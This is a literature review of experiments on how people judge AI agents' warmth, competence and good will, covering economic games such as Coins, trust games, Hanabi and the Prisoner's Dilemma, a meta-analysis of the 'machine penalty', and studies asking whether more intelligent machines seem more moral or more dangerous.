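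Some participants wrote angry comments about the selfish agents. One called them "very hostile", and another felt hatred towards an agent and imagined downloading its code to erase it. But the selfish agents were designed to be indifferent, since the formula multiplied the participant's points by zero. A hostile agent would have had a negative weight there, and it would have gone after the participant's coins in preference to its own. So at least a few people mistook indifference for malice. These are anecdotes, and McKee and colleagues don't separate comments on skilled agents from those on clumsy ones, so the comments don't show that skill made the mistake more common.

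Participants instead felt guilty toward the prosocial agents. One participant thought a co-player wasn't very smart, took some of its coins because it was easy, and felt bad about it afterwards.

### Skill as a number in a description

In Coins, people could watch what an agent did, but in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) gave people only a short description of the other player. Their 400 participants, a representative sample of US residents, each played one round of a trust game. The participant started with ten tokens and decided how many to send to the other player. The experimenters tripled that number, and the other player decided how many to give back. Researchers treat the number sent as a measure of trust because the participant gains only if the other player gives back more than the participant sent.

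The description introduced the other player as either a human or an AI agent, with a skill rating of 1/10 or 10/10 in the game. It also called the player either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for itself.

Participants sent skilled players an average of 5.56 tokens and unskilled players 4.89, and this gap did not differ significantly between humans and AI agents. The description of the player's intentions had a larger effect, as participants sent 6.31 tokens to partners and 4.16 to opponents. If people had thought that skill makes a selfish player more dangerous, the 10/10 rating should have increased the amount sent to partners and reduced the amount sent to opponents. Samson and Zaleskiewicz found no sign of this interaction between warmth and competence (p = 0.80).

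This appears to contradict the idea that skill counts against an agent with opposed interests. I would give it only moderate weight, for several reasons.

The experiment split 400 people across eight descriptions, so it could give only an imprecise estimate of how skill affects trust in opponents. A rough calculation from the published statistics puts the effect between a small decrease and an increase of about a token and a half. The stakes were also tiny, since each token was worth a penny.

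Participants may also have interpreted "skill" in different ways. The second player in a trust game only decides how much to return, so a rating of 10/10 could suggest a player who is good at keeping the money or one who understands that sharing is profitable. Similarly, the word "opponent" described the other player's intentions but also implied a contest, so the label may explain part of the large effect of warmth.

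Finally, the result measures how many tokens people sent, and people may well send more to a skilled player whose motives they trust no more than anyone else's. Samson and Zaleskiewicz asked how friendly, trustworthy and competent the other player seemed, but they used the answers to check that the descriptions had worked. They report no test of whether a 10/10 player seemed less friendly than a 1/10 player, which is the comparison that matters most here.

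The two sets of results may still be compatible. Participants in the trust game had never seen how the other player behaved, so a halo effect could have raised their trust in skilled players. But in Coins, participants saw how the agent behaved, and a skilled selfish one spent a minute taking their coins.

### Players with an AI assistant

AI can also make a human opponent more capable. Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, had people play either a trust game or the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The researchers told participants whether they, the other player or neither could consult an AI chatbot during the game. The analysis covers 484 people, 296 in the trust game and 188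 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Players without the assistant saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm, and expected them to cooperate less in the trust game. Overall cooperation did not change significantly.

This is fairly direct evidence that a technological advantage can lower perceived warmth, and it fits the idea that people think worse of a rival who threatens to outdo them. But participants were suspicious of a person rather than an AI, and Shen and colleagues varied access to help rather than demonstrated skill. Participants may have resented the unequal terms, or assumed that anyone who consults a chatbot over a small sum of money must badly want to win. A comparison with a player who was equally able without help would show how much of the effect was due to ability.

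People thought less well of the assisted players and expected less from them, but there was no detectable change in how much people cooperated overall. A drop in warmth ratings is therefore weak evidence that people will treat an AI differently.

### When the AI is on the same side

In a shared-goal task, all partners win or lose together, so a more skilled partner helps everyone. People should still rate skilled partners as less well-meaning in such a task if they penalise skill itself, but not if they penalise it only because a skilled rival can hurt them.

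Most of the evidence points to the second possibility. Participants in the Harris-Watson study were more receptive to AI teammates that seemed competent. Samson and Zaleskiewicz describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people solved a chess puzzle in teams. Participants trusted highly competent teammates more than less competent ones, whether human or AI. But both studies measured acceptance or trust, so the obvious benefits of an able teammate could have hidden a small loss of perceived good will.

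*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing perceived benevolence. The researchers instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal competence and, separately, minimal, medium or maximal warmth, which produced nine versions. Fifty-eight people, most of them young, each talked to all nine about a topic such as biology or relationship advice. They rated each version's warmth and competence and their trust in it, among other things, on a scale from 1 to 7. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced with newer models.

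People saw the more competent versions as warmer. Moving from minimal to maximal competence raised perceived warmth by 0.86 points, even though the instructions about warmth varied independently of competence. It also raised trust by 2.31 points and lowered frustration by 2.16. Warmth had a smaller effect on perceived competence, with maximal warmth adding 0.40 points.

This counts against the compensation effect as a general account of how people judge AI, since each participant had nine versions to compare. Compensation may require two rival groups, or people may judge an assistant mainly by whether it has helped them.

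The gain in warmth may not apply to AI that is already good, because all of it came from the step between minimal and medium competence. From medium to maximal competence, Kadambi and colleagues found no significant change in perceived warmth, although perceived competence and trust both rose. A chatbot that gives useless answers to a question about someone's relationship may well seem uncaring, and fixing that makes it seem kinder, but going from good answers to excellent ones seems to add no further warmth.

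There are also two measurement problems. A model told to act incompetent may give answers that are curt or evasive as well as wrong, so the researchers may have changed its manner along with its ability. When people rate how warm a chatbot is, they may be describing its tone rather than its intentions. A user can find a chatbot friendly and still suspect that it is designed to keep her talking for the company's benefit.

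Coins allows a direct comparison of selfish and prosocial agents because it includes both in the same game with the same participants. On the more plausible reading of its results, skill lowered the perceived warmth of the selfish agent and slightly raised that of the prosocial one. We would expect this if people judge warmth largely by whether an agent's interests match their own, as Samson and Zaleskiewicz note that earlier research suggests. Skill would then make the match or mismatch matter more, since a more skilled agent is better at achieving its goals.

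### Disliking skill or disliking surprises

One well-known finding about shared-goal games seems to show the opposite. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players build sequences of cards. They can see each other's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints. Playing well therefore requires working out why a partner gave a particular hint.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues paired people with two kinds of AI partner. One followed rules written by its programmers, and the other had learned the game through training. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. This shows that something other than results affects how people feel about a teammate. It does not show a penalty for skill, because the learned agent, though more technologically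 advanced, got similar results with human partners.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference while developing two questionnaires. Ninety-four students played two rounds of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent that had learned the game by playing with the rule-based one. They found out whether a partner was human only after playing with it, just before rating it.

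| Partner | Perceived cooperativity (1–6) | Sense of being a team (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Learned agent | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The large gap is between the two AI agents, so a general dislike of machines can't explain it. Attig and colleagues had predicted this gap because they expected people to find the learned agent harder to understand and anticipate. On the item closest to predictability, the human and the rule-based agent both scored 3.7, and the learned agent scored 2.3.

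That only weakly supports an explanation based on predictability. The learned agent scored between 2.1 and 2.9 on every item of the cooperativity questionnaire, so participants did not single out its unpredictability. They may have formed a poor overall impression and rated it low on everything. It may also have played badly with them. Attig and colleagues point out that agents that train with a single partner typically do well with that partner and make more mistakes with others. If so, people disliked the learned agent partly because it lacked the relevant skill of playing with a stranger.

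The correlations suggest that participants wanted a capable partner. For all three partners, people who rated their partner as more competent also felt a stronger sense of being a team (correlations of 0.53 to 0.76). Attig and colleagues found the same in a separate study in which 182 people checked facts with chatbots based on GPT-4o Mini, an older OpenAI model. These correlations are not directly comparable with the Coins odds ratios, which hold perceived warmth constant, but they give no sign that people resent a competent teammate.

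Predictability almost certainly does not explain the result in Coins, where people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one even though the clumsy agent made random moves about half of the time and was therefore less predictable. The difference between the games probably lies in what they demand of players. A Hanabi player has to interpret a partner's moves to choose her own, so erratic play ruins her reasoning. A Coins player can get by without understanding the other player, and if that player is selfish, its random moves mostly work in her favour.

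To separate skill from predictability, researchers could build two Hanabi agents that score equally well with strangers, one that follows familiar human conventions and one that does not, and then a weaker version of each. They would also need to ask players whether the partner meant well, because a player who can't follow what the partner is doing and a player who thinks it isn't trying to help can give it the same low rating for teamwork. The distinction matters more as systems improve, since a stronger system may find good moves that its human partner would never have considered. People could then rate it as a worse teammate without doubting its motives.

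## Do people distrust an AI partner's motives simply because it is an AI?

People distrust an AI partner's motives to some extent just because it is an AI, but less than their behaviour suggests. On average, they are less generous to an AI partner than to a human who performs equally well. They may expect the machine to treat them badly, or they may care less about what it gets. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, calls people's lower cooperation with machines the "machine penalty" and describes it as a recurrent finding. Researchers need to know the size and source of this penalty before they can say how rising skill changes it.

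### The size of the gap

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest estimate, combining results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. Each study compared people's responses to an artificial partner with their responses to a human partner who did the task equally well. The artificial partners included simple rule-based programs, robots and recent chatbots.

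The table gives each gap as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A negative number means people scored lower with the artificial partner or rated it lower.

| Response | Gap (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Perceived competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
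| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Likeability, including warmth | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Stated trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.65 means that about 74% of people with a human partner behave more prosocially than the average person with a machine partner. Yet people took about the same risks with both kinds of partner. If they had suspected the machine's motives and expected it to cheat, they should have been more reluctant to depend on it.

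People also rated the artificial partners as less competent than the human ones, although both performed equally well. People thus rated the artificial partners lower on both warmth and competence, whereas the compensation effect would have made the partner that seemed less competent seem warmer.

Likeability is the closest of these measures to benevolence, and the gap between human and artificial partners varied a lot between settings. It was −0.83 in games, though only four studies measured it there, and it almost disappeared when the two looked alike (−0.06). Ratings of qualities such as rapport, empathy and commitment to the customer's needs also depended on the method. Machines were rated lower when people only imagined the encounter (−0.71), but not when they interacted with the partner (0.08). Some of the coldness that people attribute to machines may therefore come from how they imagine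 machines rather than from dealing with them.

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) asked 127 people to imagine a new data analyst, either human or AI, joining their team. People had as much confidence in the AI's ability and reliability as in the human's, but less "affective" trust, which includes faith in a teammate's intentions. The lower affective trust may not reflect doubt about the AI's motives, because one question asked whether participants could talk freely about their difficulties and know that teammates would want to listen. Someone could answer no because an AI doesn't want anything, without thinking that it means harm.

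### Fear of betrayal or indifference?

Economic games can distinguish fear of betrayal from indifference to a machine's payoff. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to do this in *Algorithm exploitation*. In their trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

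Suppose a player values each of the partner's points at *w* times one of her own. As the second player, she shares if:

70 + 70*w* > 100, or *w* > 0.43

Her expectations don't appear in this formula, because the first player has already trusted her. What matters is how much she cares about the partner's points. A purely selfish first player (*w* = 0) who thinks the partner will share with probability *p* hands over the decision if:

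70*p* > 30, or *p* > 0.43

The first player's choice depends entirely on what she expects the second player to do. So if people fear betrayal by machines, they should trust a machine partner less when they play first. If they care less about a machine's payoff than a person's, they should share less with it when they play second.

The results fit indifference. As first players, 78% of participants trusted an AI and 74% trusted a human. As second players, 75% shared with a human who had trusted them, but only 34% shared with an AI that had done so. They hadn't expected the AI to be less cooperative, either: 83% of second players predicted that an AI would trust them, and 79% predicted this of a human. (The AI copied the rates at which humans had cooperated in the same game, so it was no more skilled or selfish than a person.)

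Another possibility is that people wanted to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, a game in which a player who expects her partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. Defecting would put her ahead of her partner but earn her 50 fewer points. The cooperation rate was 80% with an AI and 86% with a human, not a significant difference, so a wish to win is unlikely to be the main explanation. In the final experiment, the partner took a risk for the participant's benefit with nothing extra to gain. Of the participants who then had the chance to return the kindness, 43% did so for a human and 22% for an AI. Those who exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

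Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found a similar pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked 402 people what they would do and what they expected their partner to do. Cooperation was nearly equal, at 52% with humans and 49% with AI. But people who defected had expected their partner to cooperate in 40.6% of cases with an AI, compared with 29.5% with a human. Such exploitation therefore made up about 21% of all decisions with AI and 14% with humans. Defection by people who expected their partner to defect was, if anything, less common with AI (about 30% of all decisions, compared with 34% with humans).

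People can think well of a machine's character and still take advantage of it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma after exchanging messages with their partners, some of which were agents based on large language models. Participants knew when a partner was a machine. They rated agents designed to be purely cooperative as more trustworthy than humans, but cooperated with them less than with humans. Only a "fair" agent, which put its own interests slightly first and sometimes broke its promises, got as much cooperation as a human.

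This indifference isn't universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with an AI and 66% with a human, but the difference was not significant. Japanese participants who exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

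### More distrust of ChatGPT

The main evidence for distrust comes from *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025). In the main experiment, 2,905 participants played five games in which an early version of ChatGPT, from January 2023, sometimes decided on behalf of another participant, who still received the money. Another 647 people tried to tell the AI decisions from human ones.

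Four decisions allow a rough comparison with the 2021 experiments, although the payoffs differed.

| Decision | 2021 experiments: human / AI | ChatGPT experiment: human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner first | 74% / 78% | 74% / 62% |
| Reward the partner's trust | 75% / 34% shared | 2.55 / 2.35 tokens returned, out of 6 |
| Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% / 36% | 56% / 49% |
| Cooperate in the Stag Hunt | 86% / 80% | 76% / 70% |

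People were clearly more reluctant to trust ChatGPT than a human. They also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4), but the difference is too small to say that they expected AI to be selfish. Their caution was partly wrong, because ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. It was more justified in the trust game, where ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little.

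The two sets of results disagree less than they seem to. In the Stag Hunt, the gap was about six percentage points in both sets, but only the ChatGPT experiment had enough participants to establish a difference that small. The 2021 experiments therefore can't rule out a little distrust.

The studies differ sharply on whether people reward an AI's trust. One likely reason is that ChatGPT was playing for a real person, so even participants who didn't care about the machine had someone to be fair to. In a replication, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game, but people may care less about an institution than about a fellow participant.

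The difference in first players' trust is harder to explain. Karpus and colleagues initially told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like humans, which may have reassured them. However, participants in the replications got other descriptions and didn't expect less cooperation from an AI either. The method may matter more, because Dvorak and colleagues asked each participant to make one decision for a human partner and another for ChatGPT, and seeing the two side by side could have exaggerated a mild preference. The 2021 result looks more typical, since the meta-analysis found no average gap in trusting behaviour.

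Some of the caution towards ChatGPT may have come from uncertainty about how it would choose, not from distrust of its motives. In one game, both players picked from a list of five planets and earned more if they chose the same one, so neither could gain by betraying the other. Yet 69% of participants picked the most popular answer with a human partner, compared with 60% with ChatGPT. They seem to have been unsure what ChatGPT would pick, and the same uncertainty could have made them more careful in the other games. Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation for their results, but say they can't pinpoint the mechanism.

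### Does the gap last?

One-off games show how people treat a stranger, so they may overstate a gap that experience would close. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm and couldn't talk. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest, to separate the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour.

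Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did. Telling people they were playing with a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated this advantage. The gap didn't go away with experience. Another 190 participants were told that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this advice made essentially no difference.

In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, labelling a partner as a bot had no significant effect on cooperation in the first round, which is some evidence that people didn't start out expecting bots to betray them. From the second round, people cooperated less with supposed bots, even when the partner had just cooperated. But the study doesn't report what participants expected, so we can't tell whether they feared betrayal or were more willing to exploit a bot.

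Conversation seems to help more than experience. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, most of them against GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. Participants cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't talk to it and in 84% when they could chat before each game. With a chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points more with the AI than with another person, though the difference was borderline significant and had faded by the last games. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether conversation removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with.

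Labelling a partner as an AI may also matter less in a group. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three humans and one simple bot, and described the bot as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens.

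This is good evidence that one AI member doesn't necessarily disrupt a group's cooperation, but it is a weak test of how people see that member's motives. Participants saw only the group's total, and it made little difference whether the bot gave everything or nothing. They also had little opportunity to exploit the AI alone, because each contributed token returned 0.375 tokens to every player, so holding back would have deprived two humans as well.

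### Expecting an AI to be clever and cooperative

Few of these experiments examined what people thought about an AI's reasoning. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) did so in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, using a game called a beauty contest. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Each player therefore wants to choose a number below the average, and players who expect each other to keep applying this logic should all choose 0.

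In April 2024, 72 students played this game against other students and then against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both now long outdated. Their average choice fell from 29 against humans to 23 against the models, and the number who chose 0 rose from 3 to 11. Of those 11, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Barak and Costa-Gomes had not expected this second explanation, since the game gives players no joint gain from cooperating.

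The models did neither. Both chose 50, so any lower number would have beaten them, and misjudging the models' reasoning did not hurt the students' results.

When these students played against a machine that might reason well, they didn't accuse it of bad intent. But the evidence is thin. It comes from 11 people's explanations, and those who mentioned reasoning were mostly not those who mentioned cooperation, so it doesn't show that anyone thought the models were cooperative *because* they were clever. All the students also played against humans first, so some of the shift may come from practice.

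### From a label to a level of skill

A simple model shows why comparing an AI with a human can't reveal the effect of rising skill:

perceived good will = *a* − *b* × machine + *c* × skill + *d* × machine × skill

Here "machine" is 1 for an AI and 0 for a human. At a given level of skill, *s*, the AI label changes perceived good will by −*b* + *ds*. Making an AI one unit more skilled changes it by *c* + *d*. An experiment that compares humans and machines at a single level of skill measures the effect of the label, which does not determine the effect of skill. The same result could occur if people distrust machines equally at every level of skill, or if they trust weak machines as much as humans and strong ones much less.

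Comparing older and newer experiments doesn't solve the problem. Participants cooperated 49% of the time with the early ChatGPT, and 49% of the time with GPT-5.2 when they couldn't chat. But one game was a single encounter and the other was repeated, and the payoffs and kinds of participants also differed, so the matching rates don't show that three years of progress changed nothing.

The label may also change how competent people think their partner is. In the meta-analysis, people rated machines as less competent than equally good humans, while some beauty contest players expected machines to reason unusually well. Some of the apparent reaction to machines could therefore be a reaction to their assumed ability. To separate the two, researchers would need to vary both the label and the partner's ability, as in the 2026 trust game, and ask participants how they expect the partner to treat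 them.

In Wang and colleagues' study, participants who rated an agent as more intelligent cooperated with it more, and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation far better than perceived trustworthiness did. This is only a correlation, and people who cooperate readily may also give higher ratings. Still, if intelligence alone made people suspicious of a machine, we would expect participants to cooperate less with agents they rated as more intelligent.

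## Do people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral or more dangerous?

People who learn only that a machine is highly intelligent tend to expect it to be more moral than a less intelligent one. In some experiments they also expect it to be more dangerous. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) provides the best evidence, from nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 people in the UK. Participants read about an AI, or sometimes a man, and rated what they expected it or him to be like. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that competence erodes perceived benevolence, although the machines in these experiments took no actions that affected anyone.

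The title of the data deposit, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, dates the work to a period when chatbots improved a great deal. The AI was fictional, so it can't go out of date as the Coins agents have. But two of the experiments asked people to imagine an AI roughly as good as current models, and models have improved since then.

### OmegaAI and Tom

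Eight of the experiments concerned an imaginary system called OmegaAI, and five of those also included a man called Tom. In Study 1a, each of 695 participants read one description of either OmegaAI or Tom. Some read that experts had used many tests and rated the agent's intelligence either extremely high or very low, and that independent testers, or Tom's friends, agreed. Participants were asked to assume that these assessments were entirely correct. Others read a similar description of the agent's morality. All participants then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

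The highly intelligent version of OmegaAI scored 3.49 for morality and the unintelligent version scored 2.55. Tom's corresponding scores were 4.85 and 4.25. Across both agents, Myers and Everett report a partial eta squared of 0.11, which means that intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in morality ratings that the other factors in the analysis did not explain.

Participants in Study 1a could not compare a clever OmegaAI with a stupid one, so the compensation effect had no chance to appear. In Study 1b, 739 participants rated an agent with very low intelligence, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. For OmegaAI the breakthrough was in machine learning, and for Tom it was a pill. OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22. Compensation would have made the improved OmegaAI seem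 colder, but the effect may not apply here because people may not see an agent and its earlier self as rivals.

The table gives the average ratings of AI in the six experiments that used a general question about morality. The first number in each pair is for the less intelligent AI.

| Experiment | What participants read | Intelligence | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | AI will never match humans, or will surpass them | 4.21, 6.13 | 2.57, 3.20 | 3.26, 3.80 | 4.05, 5.08 |
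| Pilot B | OmegaAI fails, or succeeds, at designing a vaccine | 3.60, 5.42 | 2.72, 3.65 | 3.10, 4.63 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Pilot C | A chatbot like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | 4.92, 5.87 | 3.22, 3.46 | 3.82, 3.64 | 4.06, 4.89 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous agent becomes superintelligent | 2.93, 5.18 | 2.68, 3.12 | 2.96, 3.37 | 3.92, 4.81 |
| Study 1a | OmegaAI has very low, or extremely high, intelligence | 2.25, 6.24 | 2.55, 3.49 | 2.70, 4.29 | 4.38, 4.39 |
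| Study 1b | OmegaAI goes from very low to superhuman intelligence | 2.35, 5.77 | 2.43, 3.54 | 2.49, 4.29 | 4.49, 4.51 |

Perceived morality rose with perceived intelligence every time. Each extra point of intelligence added between 0.2 and 0.33 points of morality, except in Pilot B, where it added about 0.5. Pilot B's vaccine story described an AI that might save lives, and Myers and Everett dropped it from later experiments because it mixed intelligence with doing good.

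Pilot C probably best resembles ordinary progress, since it starts from a system that people already find fairly intelligent. It produced the smallest gain in perceived morality (0.24 points) and the only fall in trust, though the fall was slight and the evidence for it is weak. Similarly, in the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, extra competence stopped making the chatbot seem warmer once it was reasonably good. Gains in intelligence may make a machine seem much more moral when it starts out unintelligent, but only a little more moral when people already find it fairly intelligent.

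People also gave the intelligent machine only limited moral credit. In Study 1a, they expected the highly intelligent OmegaAI to be more moral than a stupid machine, but they still rated it 0.76 points below the average person on a scale from −3 to 3.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

A higher rating for "moral" could mean that people expect the AI to know what is right, which Myers and Everett call moral competence, or to care about doing it, which they call moral motivation. A con artist can have plenty of moral competence without the motivation, since he may predict exactly how much a lie will hurt and still tell it. It wouldn't be surprising if people thought an intelligent system understood moral rules better, but the claim about benevolence concerns motivation.

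Studies 2a (353 participants) and 2b (362) measured moral competence and moral motivation separately, with three questions each. For moral competence, participants rated how well the agent knew moral norms, could predict whether its actions would turn out well or badly, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. For moral motivation, they rated how concerned it was with avoiding harm, how motivated it was to help others, and how fair it was. Avoiding harm and helping others are close to benevolence as Mayer and colleagues define it, while fairness is closer to integrity.

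Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards. By this definition, an AI that is very good at emptying other people's bank accounts is highly intelligent. Some AI safety researchers argue that intelligence in this sense can be combined with almost any goal, a view called the orthogonality thesis.

| Rating | OmegaAI: low, high intelligence | Tom: low, high intelligence |
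|---|---|---|
| Moral competence, Study 2a | 2.08, 4.01 | 3.05, 5.64 |
| Moral motivation, Study 2a | 2.77, 4.03 | 3.79, 4.65 |
| Moral competence, Study 2b | 2.22, 4.73 | 3.22, 5.63 |
| Moral motivation, Study 2b | 2.76, 4.51 | 3.94, 4.78 |

Intelligence raised perceived moral competence more than perceived moral motivation, but it clearly raised both. People thought an AI that was better at achieving its goals would also have better goals. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if rising competence eroded perceived benevolence.

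The evidence is mixed on whether people expect greater intelligence to improve a machine's morals more than a person's. In Study 2b, which used the before-and-after design, moral motivation rose more for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56), where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. But OmegaAI started well below Tom and still finished slightly below him, so much of its larger gain may have been catching up. In Study 2a, where each participant read one description, the effects were almost identical (0.89 and 0.88). When 365 people in Study 3 were asked directly how much a leap in intelligence would change an agent's traits, the moral gains they expected again did not differ significantly between OmegaAI and Tom.

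The low starting point raises another problem, because people who think the AI has no motives at all can also rate its moral motivation low. Many people see real assistants this way. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a US survey from September 2025, 47% of the 353 people asked said their main AI assistant probably or definitely had no intentions, and 37% said it did have intentions. Some of the rise in moral motivation could therefore mean that participants began to see OmegaAI as capable of caring, rather than that they stopped thinking ill of it.

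It is unclear why people make the inference. Participants knew about OmegaAI's ability but nothing about its conduct, and a halo effect should be easiest to see under those conditions. Myers and Everett doubt that a halo is the whole explanation, because the effects were uneven. For instance, raising an agent's morality generally increased its perceived intelligence more than raising its intelligence increased its perceived morality. That seems a weak objection, since a halo need not be equally strong in both directions.

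They also consider whether people assume that the developers of an advanced AI took care to make it ethical, which would be a sensible inference about many real products. But in the before-and-after stories, the change came only from a breakthrough in intelligence, and Tom, who has no developers, also became more moral.

### How a machine can seem better and more dangerous

Ratings of danger followed a different pattern from ratings of morality. They rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points in Pilots A, C and D, hardly changed in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, where the evidence was too weak to support a conclusion. In Pilots A and D, greater intelligence made AI seem more moral, more trustworthy and more dangerous. Participants in Study 3 also expected all three to increase.

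These views are compatible. A parent can think that her son is kinder and more responsible at seventeen than he was at five, trust him with more, and worry more about the harm he could do now that he drives. In rough terms:

danger = chance of acting badly × damage if it does

Suppose someone thinks a weak AI has a 20% chance of acting badly and would then do 1 unit of damage. She thinks a strong AI is better motivated and has only a 10% chance of acting badly, but could do 5 units. The expected damage rises from 0.2 to 0.5 units. She can reasonably trust the strong AI more on any one occasion, since it is more likely to do the right thing, and still call it more dangerous. If she thought it could do only 2 units of damage, the two changes would cancel out and her danger rating would stay the same, as the average rating did in Study 1a.

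Myers and Everett similarly suggest that intelligence raises perceived danger by adding to what an AI could do and lowers it by improving the AI's expected motives. Study 3 gives this some support, because participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation tended to expect a smaller increase in danger. The expected gain in moral competence was not detectably related to the expected increase in danger. However, these are correlations between answers, and averages can't show how many individuals held all three views, since some participants may have become more trusting while others became more afraid.

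Danger ratings may have risen in some experiments and not in others because the less intelligent machines used for comparison differed. People gave the very unintelligent OmegaAI a danger rating of between 4.4 and 4.7, compared with about 4 for the ChatGPT-like and basic systems in Pilots C and D. Making an inept machine competent removes the danger from its mistakes but adds another danger, so the total may barely change, whereas making an already competent machine superintelligent mostly adds danger. If this is right, Pilots C and D are a better guide to how people will react to further progress, but the experiments' descriptions of the machines differed in other ways too.

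Greater intelligence also made Tom seem more dangerous. After he took the pill, his danger rating rose from 3.34 to 3.98 in Study 1b and from 3.33 to 3.87 in Study 2b, while OmegaAI's stayed flat or fell slightly. Myers and Everett write that greater intelligence made Tom seem less dangerous in Study 1a, but his average rating in their own data rose slightly, from 3.18 to 3.40, and the change was not significant. People generally rated the AI as more dangerous than Tom, but except in Study 3, they did not find an increase in intelligence more alarming in the AI than in him.

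### How much weight the descriptions can bear

The experiments are large, preregistered and consistent about morality. Their main weakness as a test of the claim is that OmegaAI had no interests that conflicted with the participants' and took nothing from them. In Coins, by contrast, the skilled selfish agent competed with people, and it probably looked colder than the clumsy one. Myers and Everett's results concern what people assume about a capable machine before they see how it behaves. Even if those assumptions are favourable, people could abandon them after facing a skilled opponent.

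The wording may also have encouraged the inference. In Study 1a, participants read about OmegaAI's intelligence and then had to say what they expected it to be like "given" that intelligence. They had no other information, so they could either use it or give an arbitrary number. In the before-and-after experiments, people answered the same question twice with news of a huge breakthrough in between, which may have suggested to them that their answer should change. Study 1a didn't repeat the question and still found a sizeable effect on how moral people expected OmegaAI to be, so that suggestion can't explain all of the results.

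The studies use only one question each to measure trust and danger, and they do the same for morality except in Studies 2a, 2b and 3. The word "dangerous" is especially ambiguous because participants could be thinking of a hostile AI, an error-prone one or one that criminals use.

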